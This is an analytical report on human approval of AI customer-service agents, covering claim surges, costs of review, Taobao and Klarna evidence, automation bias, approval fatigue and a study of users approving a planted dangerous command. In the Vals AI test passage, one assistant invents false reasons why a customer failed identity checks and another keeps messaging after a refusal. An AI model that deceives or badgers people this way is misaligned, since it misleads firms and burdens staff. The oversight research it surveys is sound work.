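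The most systematic evidence is about governments. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in requests. Requests had become more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. In nearly all the cases, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. The study can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. Its findings suggest that the near-term risk is highest where a claim is worth money and the effort of filing has kept demand down, which is also true of many refunds.

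According to TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, the testing company Vals AI told six assistants to try everything possible to recover a fare after the claim deadline had passed. In a simulation of up to 12 weeks, xAI's Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages within 15 days, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 sent eight in all. Each assistant had only one run, so the results are weak evidence of which model is more persistent in general, but they show that an agent may keep sending messages after a refusal.

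Other accounts are opinion or reports without figures. Birnbaum (2026), in *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, compares the volume of agents' claims to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by overloading it. He is an executive in customer-service technology and gives no data. Avaya's *The Customer Agent Stampede*, also from a vendor, treats a surge as a planning scenario and acknowledges that the evidence doesn't show how often surges happen. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* says that organisations report receiving more complaints, and that these are longer and take more time to handle.

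If that is right, the approvers' workload grows for two reasons, since it is the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. With 10% more requests and 10% longer reviews, the retailer's utilisation reaches 97% and the mean wait reaches 25 minutes. With 12% more of each, the work exceeds what five approvers can do.

Repeated claims could have the same effect. The careful approver refuses 15 requests a day. If customers' agents refiled each one ten times, and the retailer's agent passed them all on for approval, the approver would receive 150 more requests a day and utilisation would reach 100%. Long waits don't stop an AI agent from refiling as they would a person. Avaya recommends linking requests to a lasting case record, which would let the retailer attach a repeated claim to the earlier refusal and send it to an approver only if it contains new evidence.

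It isn't clear whether such a surge would contain more bad requests or fewer. Agents that pursue small valid claims their owners would have dropped raise the share of valid requests. But in the Vals AI test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the customer couldn't complete the bank's identity checks. People also use AI to fake evidence. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* describes a shopper who sent the linen company Boll & Branch apparently AI-generated photos of torn sheets. Staff asked to see the damage on a video call, and the shopper never replied. Such a check can easily take longer than 4 minutes, so approvers hurrying to clear a queue are likely to skip it.

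## What human review does to the savings from automation

A video call about torn sheets uses staff time, which firms usually bring in an agent to save. Reviews therefore reduce the retailer's gains from automation, as do cases the agent can't finish.

### Calculating the net saving

The net saving is the staff cost a firm avoids, minus the costs of the agent, reviews, delay and repair. Repair costs are what the firm spends or loses because of the agent's mistakes, such as a second conversation with the customer or a refund it should have refused.

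Suppose the retailer's staff used to handle all 2,000 refund cases a day at 4 dollars each, and the agent now handles them at 1 dollar each. That saves 6,000 dollars a day before the cost of human review. At 2 dollars per review, the saving falls as follows.

| Cases reviewed | Cost of reviews | Saving left | Share of gross saving lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 (refunds above 143 dollars) | 400 dollars | 5,600 dollars | 7% |
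| 600 (refunds above 50 dollars) | 1,200 dollars | 4,800 dollars | 20% |
| 2,000 (every refund) | 4,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars | 67% |

A reviewed case costs 3 dollars, only 1 dollar less than when staff did all the work. Approvers cost 30 dollars an hour, so a review that takes 6 minutes instead of 4 eliminates the saving. Large refunds may have taken staff longer than average, though, so the agent may save more than 1 dollar on each.

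The price of 2 dollars also leaves out the approvers' idle time between reviews. With that time included, five approvers cost 1,500 dollars a day, and reviews take 25% of the gross saving instead of 20%, unless the approvers have other work to fill the gaps.

Reviews also stop some bad refunds, as did the staff who used to handle these cases. Suppose staff caught half of the 12 bad requests a day above the limit, and the retailer lost 900 dollars a day on the rest. With the agent, it loses 1,800 dollars a day without review and 540 with careful approvers who catch 70%. The next table adds wrong refusals (1% of good requests, at 40 dollars each). It also assumes that one waiting customer in twenty writes again, which costs 4 dollars to answer, though hardly anyone waits when the approver approves everything unread.

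| Dollars a day | No review | 600 reviewed carefully | 600 approved unread | 200 largest reviewed carefully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gross saving | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Reviews | 0 | −1,200 | −1,200 | −400 |
| Bad refunds, compared with staff | −900 | +360 | −900 | −88 |
| Wrong refusals and repeat contacts | 0 | −355 | 0 | −118 |
| Net saving | 5,100 | 4,805 | 3,900 | 5,394 |

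Automation still saves money in every column, but the savings vary by about 1,500 dollars a day depending on the choice of control. Paying approvers who don't read the files saves the least. Careful review of all 600 requests saves slightly less than no review because the 50-dollar limit is too low.

All of this assumes that the retailer stops paying for the staff time it no longer needs. If the same people work the same hours and the firm finds nothing else for them to do, it avoids no staff costs.

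### Alibaba's experiment with supervised chats

In an experiment on its shopping platform Taobao from 15 to 31 August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results, which cover 680,676 chats. Records from the two weeks before the experiment let the researchers compare how each group changed.

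The agent took on only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the sample. Supervising workers could watch these chats while handling the rest of their work as usual. If monitoring software detected a frustrated customer or a problem the agent couldn't handle, it passed the chat to the worker, who finished it. Workers could also step in unprompted. Because workers took over chats rather than approving refunds, the experiment bears on sign-off only indirectly.

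On standardised problems, chats with the supervised agent were about 15% shorter than those in the comparison group, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. This could be chance, since the estimate is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points, but a second analysis by hour instead of by day found a significant rise. These results don't show that the agent solved as many problems as people did. But even a 5-point rise would mean only 100 more contacts a day at the retailer, which would cost 400 dollars a day if staff answered them.

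The averages cover chats that differed widely. The agent handled 11,069 chats under supervision, and 35% of them ended without a human takeover. The researchers matched each supervised chat with a similar one handled entirely by a worker in the other group.

| How the chat went | Number of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No takeover | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
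| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

(The study reports logarithmic coefficients as if they were percentages. The durations here are converted, so its fall of "64.6 percent" appears as 48%.)

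When a worker took over because the problem was too hard for the agent, the customer lost some time but was not measurably less satisfied. Takeovers prompted by customer frustration went much worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to workers giving up on chats that seemed lost. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after these takeovers, compared with 10.0 when the problem was too hard for the agent, and did less to look for information or offer solutions. They also contributed a smaller share of the exchanges, partly because the software called them in later in the conversation.

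The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the workers. The researchers could match chats on the type of problem and the customer's history, but not on how annoyed the customer would have become with a person, so the frustrated group includes some customers who would have been unhappy with anyone. The better results when workers stepped in unprompted call for the same caution, since workers may have picked chats they could still rescue. Early takeover probably helps, but the experiment did not randomise its timing.

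Customers whose chats the agent finished alone were no more likely to contact the firm again, but their ratings fell almost as much as those of the frustrated group. The study suggests they disliked the agent's manner. A firm that tracks only time spent and repeat contacts would miss this dissatisfaction.

### Shorter chats and paid labour

Chat duration, the time from the first message to the last, is a poor measure of paid labour because Taobao's workers typically had three chats open at once and spent only 248 of an average chat's 462 seconds on the chat itself. The number of messages workers wrote is probably a better measure. They wrote about 6.4 per supervised chat, including chats without a takeover, compared with 13.8 messages to the customer in the average chat of the whole sample. The agent may therefore have roughly halved the typing, although the 13.8 figure includes harder problems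 and the 6.4 figure leaves out the time workers spent watching.

Alibaba doesn't seem to have saved any wages on these chats during the experiment. It paid workers for standardised chats by volume, whether the agent or the worker handled them, and the number of chats each worker had open did not measurably change. Alibaba also had to pay to run the agent, though the study reports no costs. It could later turn the saved effort into money by lowering the rate or giving each worker more chats. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

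The clearest gain came on the other 94% of chats, which the agent never touched. Workers who supervised the agent finished these chats 1.8% faster, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher, apparently because workers switched away to other chats less often. Across all chats, duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. The small rise in ratings on most chats offset a large fall on the few the agent handled. If both effects stayed the same as the agent took on more chats, the loss in ratings would outweigh the gain once it handled about 18% of them. This estimate is rough because relieving workers of more chats might also help the remaining customers more.

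Sign-off is unlikely to bring this benefit. The Taobao agent reduced the work of staff who were busy with other customers, whereas an approval request gives staff more to read. If the retailer's approvers also answer chats, each request interrupts them.

Takeovers matter more for the retailer's budget. If staff had to take over 65% of its 2,000 daily cases at the full 4 dollars each, the takeovers would cost 5,200 dollars and leave 800 dollars of the gross saving. Reviewing 600 refunds would then turn that saving into a loss of 400 dollars a day. If the agent had already done a quarter of the work when staff took over, the retailer would still save 900 dollars a day after review. Agents have improved greatly since August 2024, so 65% is probably too high for a current one. A firm should still know its own takeover rate before deciding how much review it can afford.

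### Klarna's claims and its reported costs

Klarna, a Swedish payments company that lets shoppers pay later, is probably the best-known firm to have moved service work to AI and then talked about bringing people back. In February 2024 it published results from the first month of an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's *Klarna* lists 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and work equivalent to that of 700 full-time staff. It also lists customer satisfaction on a par with human service, 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and a drop in the time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to less than 2. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by 40 million dollars in 2024.

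In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the 40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside customer service suppliers that year and what it now expected to spend on them. The figure is therefore a forecast of avoided staff costs. Siemiatkowski mentioned no deduction for running the assistant or correcting its mistakes.

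Klarna's saving of $40 million a year works out to about $1.45 per conversation, at 2.3 million conversations a month. If Klarna had paid $2 each to review 30% of those conversations, the same share as at the retailer, the reviews would have cost about 41% of the saving.

Comparing 2 minutes with 11 may also overstate the assistant's advantage, since the chats it handled were probably easier than average. Klarna needed the equivalent of 3,000 outsourced workers before the launch, so the work of 700 is about 23% of the total, although the assistant handled two thirds of the chats. Easier chats could explain part of that gap, and the rest could come from phone calls and emails, or from chats that the assistant started and people finished.

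Klarna's accounts provide a check on these claims, though a rough one, because they combine customer service with other operations.

| Period | Customer service and operations, million dollars |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 287 |
| 2023 | 240 |
| 2024 | 203 |
| January to September 2025 | 155 |
| January to September 2026 | 166 |

The annual figures come from the prospectus for Klarna's US share listing. The newsletter Fintech Takes pointed out that costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and by $37 million in 2024, after its launch. The 2024 fall is close to the promised $40 million, but Klarna was already cutting these costs by other means, so the assistant may not have caused all of it.

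A figure that Klarna published in May 2025 has a similar problem. According to CX Dive, a trade publication, the company said that its customer service costs had fallen from 32 cents per transaction in early 2023 to 19 cents in early 2025. That period begins about a year before the assistant launched, so the 40% fall includes savings that had nothing to do with it.

Siemiatkowski told investors in November 2025 that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025). The article gives no period for the saving, which could be a yearly rate or the total since launch. CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025) puts the number of staff at 853 and dates the earlier figure of 700 to the beginning of 2025, but Klarna had published the 700 figure in February 2024,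 so the increase took 21 months.

Klarna's customer service and operations costs have since risen. They were 112 million dollars in the first half of 2026, up from 102 million, according to *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), and 54 million in the third quarter, up from 53 million (Klarna, 2026). The value of purchases through Klarna grew faster, by 18% in the second quarter and 10% in the third, so the cost per dollar of purchases still fell slightly. Klarna doesn't report in either release how much the assistant contributed. Klarna may well be saving money compared with what human service would now cost, but outsiders can't verify the amount.

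### Layoffs, headcount and shares of chats

Press reports often conflate Klarna's 2022 layoffs, the later fall in its headcount, and its reduced need for outsourced service workers. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* says Klarna had "effectively replaced 700 people with a chatbot" by 2024. A second CX Dive article says the firm laid off workers when it committed fully to AI.

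Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna had cut about 800 jobs in 2022 because investor sentiment had changed, and that none of them were in customer service. He said the assistant had not led to any layoffs of employees in the short term. The 700 figure measured capacity at outside suppliers. Some of the suppliers' workers may have lost their jobs as a result, but Klarna's figures don't cover them.

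Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to prospectus figures reported by Banking Dive. The larger fall, in 2023, came before the assistant's launch. The filing attributes the reduction to a decision to cut headcount and use AI across the business, and Siemiatkowski said in 2024 that the company was shrinking because it did not replace people who left. Fortune (2025) wrote that Klarna had reduced its workforce by about 40% "as it automated more customer service duties", but the reduction and the automation mostly affected different people.

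Reports also differ on how much of the work the assistant handles. Klarna originally claimed two thirds of customer service chats, but in May 2025 CX Dive reported two thirds of all customer inquiries, which would include phone and email. The same article reports an 82% improvement in response times and a 25% drop in repeat issues since launch. A fall from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%, and the 25% also matches the first-month announcement, so these figures are probably the old results and don't show how the assistant performed in its second year.

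### Why Klarna returned to human staff

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). In September he told Reuters that Klarna had probably "over indexed" on cutting costs and had spent six months correcting course (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025). He was referring to the company's use of AI in general, including its replacement of purchased software.

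The change was smaller than the headlines implied. The pilot began with two freelance workers, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and would keep leaving other vacancies unfilled. CX Dive reported that one aim of the pilot was to replace the thousands of outsourced workers Klarna still used. Much of the planned shift was therefore from one kind of human service to another. The assistant's reported workload then rose to 853 full-time equivalents by November. Klarna seems to have added better human service alongside the assistant without taking much work away from it.

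It is unclear what had got worse. In the same month that Siemiatkowski spoke of lower quality, Klarna claimed in its quarterly report that customer satisfaction had held steady, as Finextra also records. Both statements could be true if difficult cases were handled worse but average satisfaction did not fall. He may also have meant the outsourced staff, since he went on to say that Klarna would invest in "the quality of the human support". The tech writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the documentation accurately and quickly passed him on to a person, which would make the quality of that person's help especially important.

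Nothing in these statements, filings or articles suggests that approval queues played a part. OpenAI says the assistant can manage refunds and returns but doesn't say which of them need a person's approval, and Siemiatkowski never mentioned delayed refunds or overloaded approvers. Klarna's experience is therefore evidence that a firm can regret judging its customer service mainly by cost, but it provides no evidence for or against human sign-off.

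### McDonald's and surveys of firms and customers

Ivanova reports that McDonald's ended a three-year trial of an AI system for taking drive-through orders. The system's mistakes included an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets and an attempt to put bacon on ice cream. Without figures for labour saved or orders corrected, it's impossible to tell whether McDonald's ended the trial because of the cost of correcting mistakes. Wrong orders are also easier to notice than bad refunds, because the customer usually objects.

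Ivanova presents Klarna's change of course as typical, citing an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only one AI project in four had delivered the promised return. The survey covers AI projects of every kind, so it can't show how often customer service projects disappoint, or whether human review is the cause. But 64% of the executives said fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Firms that buy agents this way are unlikely to have worked out the net saving beforehand, and may struggle to do so later if they never recorded what a case cost when staff handled it.

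Customer surveys suggest that speed alone won't make up for worse service. In a March 2025 survey by Five9, which sells contact-centre software, 86% of customers said empathy and human connection mattered more than a quick response, according to CX Dive. A vendor's survey of stated preferences is weak evidence, but Taobao customers also rated the agent's chats lower, even when these took half as long. Neither result concerns customers waiting for money. Someone owed 160 dollars for a broken grinder might prefer an impersonal agent that pays at once to a sympathetic approver who answers tomorrow.

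## Automation bias: leaning on the agent's recommendation

The calculations so far mostly assume that careful approvers catch 70% of bad requests. Real approvers may do worse, because every request reaches them with the agent's recommendation to pay. Automation bias means giving a machine's recommendation more weight than its reliability warrants, instead of checking the request.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. For example, an approver accepts the agent's proposal to refund a cracked grinder, although the customer's photo shows a different model. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, the card company may already have returned the money, but the agent gives no warning and the approver never opens the payment record. The firm pays a bad refund in both cases, but reading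 the file more closely would have caught only the mismatched photo.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. It concerns what people look at, and it can occur even when there is no recommendation to follow. Approval fatigue develops over repeated requests, whereas automation bias can affect the first request of the day.

In practice, bias and complacency overlap. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of such errors, describes a weak and a strong form of the bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. The weak form resembles complacency, and the retailer could detect it by logging whether approvers open the photo. The log would not reveal the strong form, because an approver with that bias opens the photo,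 sees the wrong grinder and still approves.

### When approving without looking makes sense

An approver who is right 98% of the time without checking may be biased or sensible, depending on how much effort a check would take and what it could reveal.

A 2-dollar check on an average refund of 150 dollars breaks even only if it catches 67% of bad requests, ignoring wrong refusals. On a 290-dollar refund, it needs to catch only 34%. On a 60-dollar refund, even a perfect check would cost more than it saves, so approving the refund unread is sensible.

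The errors an approver can catch depend largely on whether they have information the agent lacks. If the agent missed the card company's payment because it has no access to those records, an approver who sees only the agent's file will miss it too, however long they read. An approver with the same information as the agent can still catch something it misread, but may also overrule it when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), found that people working with an AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but did better than either alone when people were better at it. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two partners, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

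Even evidence against a claim doesn't always justify a refusal. Let q be the chance that a request is bad once the approver has read the file. With L and K again standing for the losses from a bad refund and a wrong refusal, refusing is better when

q × L > (1 − q) × K

With L at 150 dollars and K at 40, q has to exceed 21%. The approver starts from a prevalence p of 2%, so the evidence must be a certain number of times as common among bad requests as among good ones. That number is

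(K / L) × (1 − p) / p = 0.27 × 49, or about 13

A rude tone in the chat might be twice as common among bad requests as among good ones. That would raise the chance that this request is bad from 2% to about 4%, and the approver should still pay. Paying would therefore not be a sign of automation bias. A photo of the wrong grinder might be a hundred times as common among bad requests, which would raise the chance from 2% to 67%, so an approver who paid despite the photo would probably be showing automation bias.

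The firm should decide whether refunds can be approved unread, because the approver saves the four minutes but the firm bears the loss. If approving unread is the best policy for some class of refunds, the firm can drop sign-off for that class.

### The flight simulator experiments

In the best-known experiment on automation bias, people could easily see evidence that contradicted the computer aid. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without the aid, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. For half of them, the aid announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction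 on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. The figures for the aid's failures come from subtracting the reported errors or, in one case, from the totals.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aid gave correct advice (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
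| Aid failed to announce the event (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, but they did better overall because it helped on the 88 ordinary events. The article's abstract says people without automation outperformed those with it, which is true only of the events where the aid failed.

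Someone who only followed the aid would have scored 88 out of 100. The students correctly handled 5.6 of the 12 events on which the aid failed but mishandled 5 on which it was right, so their own judgement added less than one event in a hundred. Approvers could cancel out their own work in the same way if they stopped some bad refunds but also refused good ones, and those refusals cost the firm as much as the stopped refunds saved.

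The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 and 0.66). Distrusting a refund agent in general may therefore not be enough to make an approver check its proposals.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied how well people monitor a machine that acts by itself. Volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel while an automatic system detected and corrected engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between about 56% and 87.5% every ten minutes for others. People noticed roughly 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied but only about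 33% when it stayed constant. The difference disappeared in a second experiment, in which volunteers only had to watch the engine.

A refund agent that is right 98% of the time, every day, is much closer to the constant condition. The second experiment suggests that approvers who also answer chats are more at risk than those who only review, though watching a gauge for two hours is quite different from reading a customer's file.

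### Experts and training

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argue that attention is central to both, because people with several tasks shift it away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. They conclude that both affect experts as well as novices, that practice doesn't remove complacency, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

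Training can reduce automation bias, though it does not prevent it. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared three sets of instructions. Students told that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a reliable difference. A third group, taught about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, or 43% of the wrong instructions. That was about a third fewer than the first group. Training made no clear difference to omission errors. Neither displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction nor adding a second crew member reduced either kind of error.

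More recent evidence from medicine shows that experts are less susceptible to automation bias but still substantially affected. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. None of these figures is for unaided reading, so the drops combine the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below it.

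A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, was designed to compare the effects of flawed and error-free advice from language models on doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In what appear to be the trial's results, reported by the newsletter AI-Rx, the control group scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. This difference measures the harm from the errors, though the newsletter presents it as the effect of AI assistance. All the doctors had already been trained in AI, so the trial can't show whether training made them less vulnerable to flawed advice.

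### What makes people correct an AI's answer

The largest of these experiments used office work, which is closer to refunds. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables and marked the suggested value for each as correct or incorrect. The analysis covers the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

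Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. They accepted more wrong values, which is the only effect the abstract mentions, but they also rejected fewer right ones. As a result, accuracy rose slightly, from 66% to 68%, or didn't change, depending on the analysis.

Refund software often creates the same imbalance by asking for a reason only when the approver refuses. At the retailer, a 10-percentage-point fall in the catch rate would cost about 180 dollars a day, while a 1-point fall in the rate of wrong refusals would save about 235 dollars. Asking for a reason only for refusals could therefore save or lose money, and the firm would have to measure both rates to find out which. Requiring a short reason for approvals too would remove the imbalance. However, at 15 seconds each, these reasons would cost about 75 dollars a day, and some approvers would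 no doubt paste in the same sentence every time.

The kind of error affected whether workers corrected it more than anything the researchers varied at random. Workers corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure. If the same holds for refunds, approvers will usually notice $610 in place of $160 but will often miss that the shop's policy excludes the item. To catch such errors, approvers need to see the rule stated clearly next to the facts it applies to.

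A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Whether the AI's first three answers were all right or all wrong didn't matter either. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct answers. More than half of the AI's answers were wrong in the part Beck and colleagues analysed, whereas in a queue where 98% of requests are good, sceptical approvers could easily cost more in wrong refusals than they save. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from other workers in ways that explain part of the result.

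### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

People don't always follow a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016 a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 and, for the highest-risk cases, a "mandatory" label that they could override only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered a fault that had fed some wrong data into the scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and checked what workers had done when the displayed score was wrong. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the program began.

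Workers investigated 66% of the cases with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at noticing risk that the program had underestimated. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their judgement seems to have been sound, because social workers then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

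The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated these cases about as often as those with correct scores, except in the top range. Many of the errors were also small, so following the displayed score would often have done little harm. Because the study looks back at past decisions, it can't prove which features of the job helped.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers didn't always follow the program. The workers heard the call and could open the original records, which still held the correct information when the program's copy didn't. They had time to look, and they had done the job before the program existed. The program also displayed only a number, with no explanation that might have discouraged them from opening the records.

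A refund approver may have none of this. The agent has already talked to the customer, and the approver may have only the agent's file and about 4 minutes to review it. An approver hired after the agent was introduced may never have settled a claim alone. Call workers also investigated about 45% of reports, so deciding either way was routine for them, whereas even the careful approver described earlier approves 97.5% of requests.

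The retailer can give approvers some of the information and practice they lack. Links to the full chat, the courier's scans and the payment record would show them what the agent may have missed or misread, and new approvers could spend a few weeks settling claims without the agent. With a limit of 143 dollars, spending two more minutes on each of the 200 remaining requests would cost 200 dollars a day, which is worthwhile if it raises the catch rate by at least 17 percentage points.

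Evidence against automation bias is thinner for newer systems. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, though it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong one.

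### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

If the agent's recommendation shapes how approvers read the evidence, the firm could hide the recommendation until they have made a provisional decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. They want agent software to include deliberate points of friction that make overseers think.

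In *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs for making people think before accepting an AI's advice. One asked participants to decide before seeing the advice, and the other two slowed them down. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which suggests that busy approvers would look for ways around them.

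Deciding first doesn't stop people from adopting a bad suggestion afterwards. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. The ranking improved for 65 and got worse for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They knew it had changed their minds but apparently couldn't tell whether it had helped. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether the order mattered.

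A further difficulty with sign-off is that approvers know the agent wants to pay, because otherwise the request wouldn't be in the queue. The software can still hide the amount and terms and ask what the approver would offer the grinder's owner. An approver who writes "160 dollars once we have the grinder back" would then notice that the agent proposed to let the customer keep it. The retailer could also mix in large claims that the agent wants to refuse, so approvers can't assume the answer. This would also catch valid claims the agent was about to turn down.

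If deciding first adds a minute to each review, 60 requests an hour would take up all of five approvers' time and the queue would keep growing. If approvers decide first on only the 200 largest requests, the extra minute costs 100 dollars a day and pays for itself if the catch rate rises by about 9 points. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Conti, 2026), a review written with Giuseppe Romeo, gives some reason to hope for such a rise. It concludes that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, but that putting more effort into verification makes people less complacent about wrong advice.

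If the retailer hid the proposal on a random half of requests, it could also measure its approvers' automation bias as the difference in catch rate between the two halves. With all 600 requests in the queue, each half would contain about 6 bad ones a day. If the catch rates were 70% and 35%, about five days of requests would probably be enough to show the difference. A 10-point difference would take about two months to show. Either way, someone would have to re-examine every request, including the approved ones, which would cost at least $1,200 a day.

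## Approval fatigue: attention that falls with repetition

Each of the retailer's five approvers reads about 120 requests a day, and nearly all of them deserve approval. Approval fatigue is the fall in scrutiny as requests accumulate, so an approver who consistently misses half of the bad requests throughout the day doesn't have it. That approver might be trusting the agent's recommendation too much or reading files that leave out the important facts.

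### Three explanations and what they predict

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. An approver who has seen the same prompt a hundred times may press "approve" before reading the text. Depletion is the idea that careful decisions use up a limited capacity, leaving too little late in a shift. Approvers may also have learned to expect harmless requests, and so see no point in reading them even when fully rested.

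These explanations lead to different remedies.

| Explanation | A break | Fewer requests | More varied requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | Helps for a while | Helps if the requests removed look alike | Helps |
| Depletion | Helps | Helps, whichever requests go | Doesn't help, and may tire people more |
| Learned expectation | Doesn't help | Helps only if harmless requests go and the bad ones stay | Helps only if the differences point to real risk |

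Approvers can quickly learn to expect that requests are fine. Suppose a new approver guesses that one request in 10 is bad, and holds this view as firmly as if they had already seen 10 requests. After 50 more that all look fine, their estimate falls to one in 60, or 1.7%, which is close to the true rate at the retailer. But approvers count the bad requests they missed as fine, because nobody tells them otherwise, so the estimate can keep falling and give them even less reason to read.

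### Anthropic's test with one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports probably the largest study of people approving an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

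Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline accounts for few of the misses. If the rate had stayed at 17%, the testers would have caught 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still missed 874.

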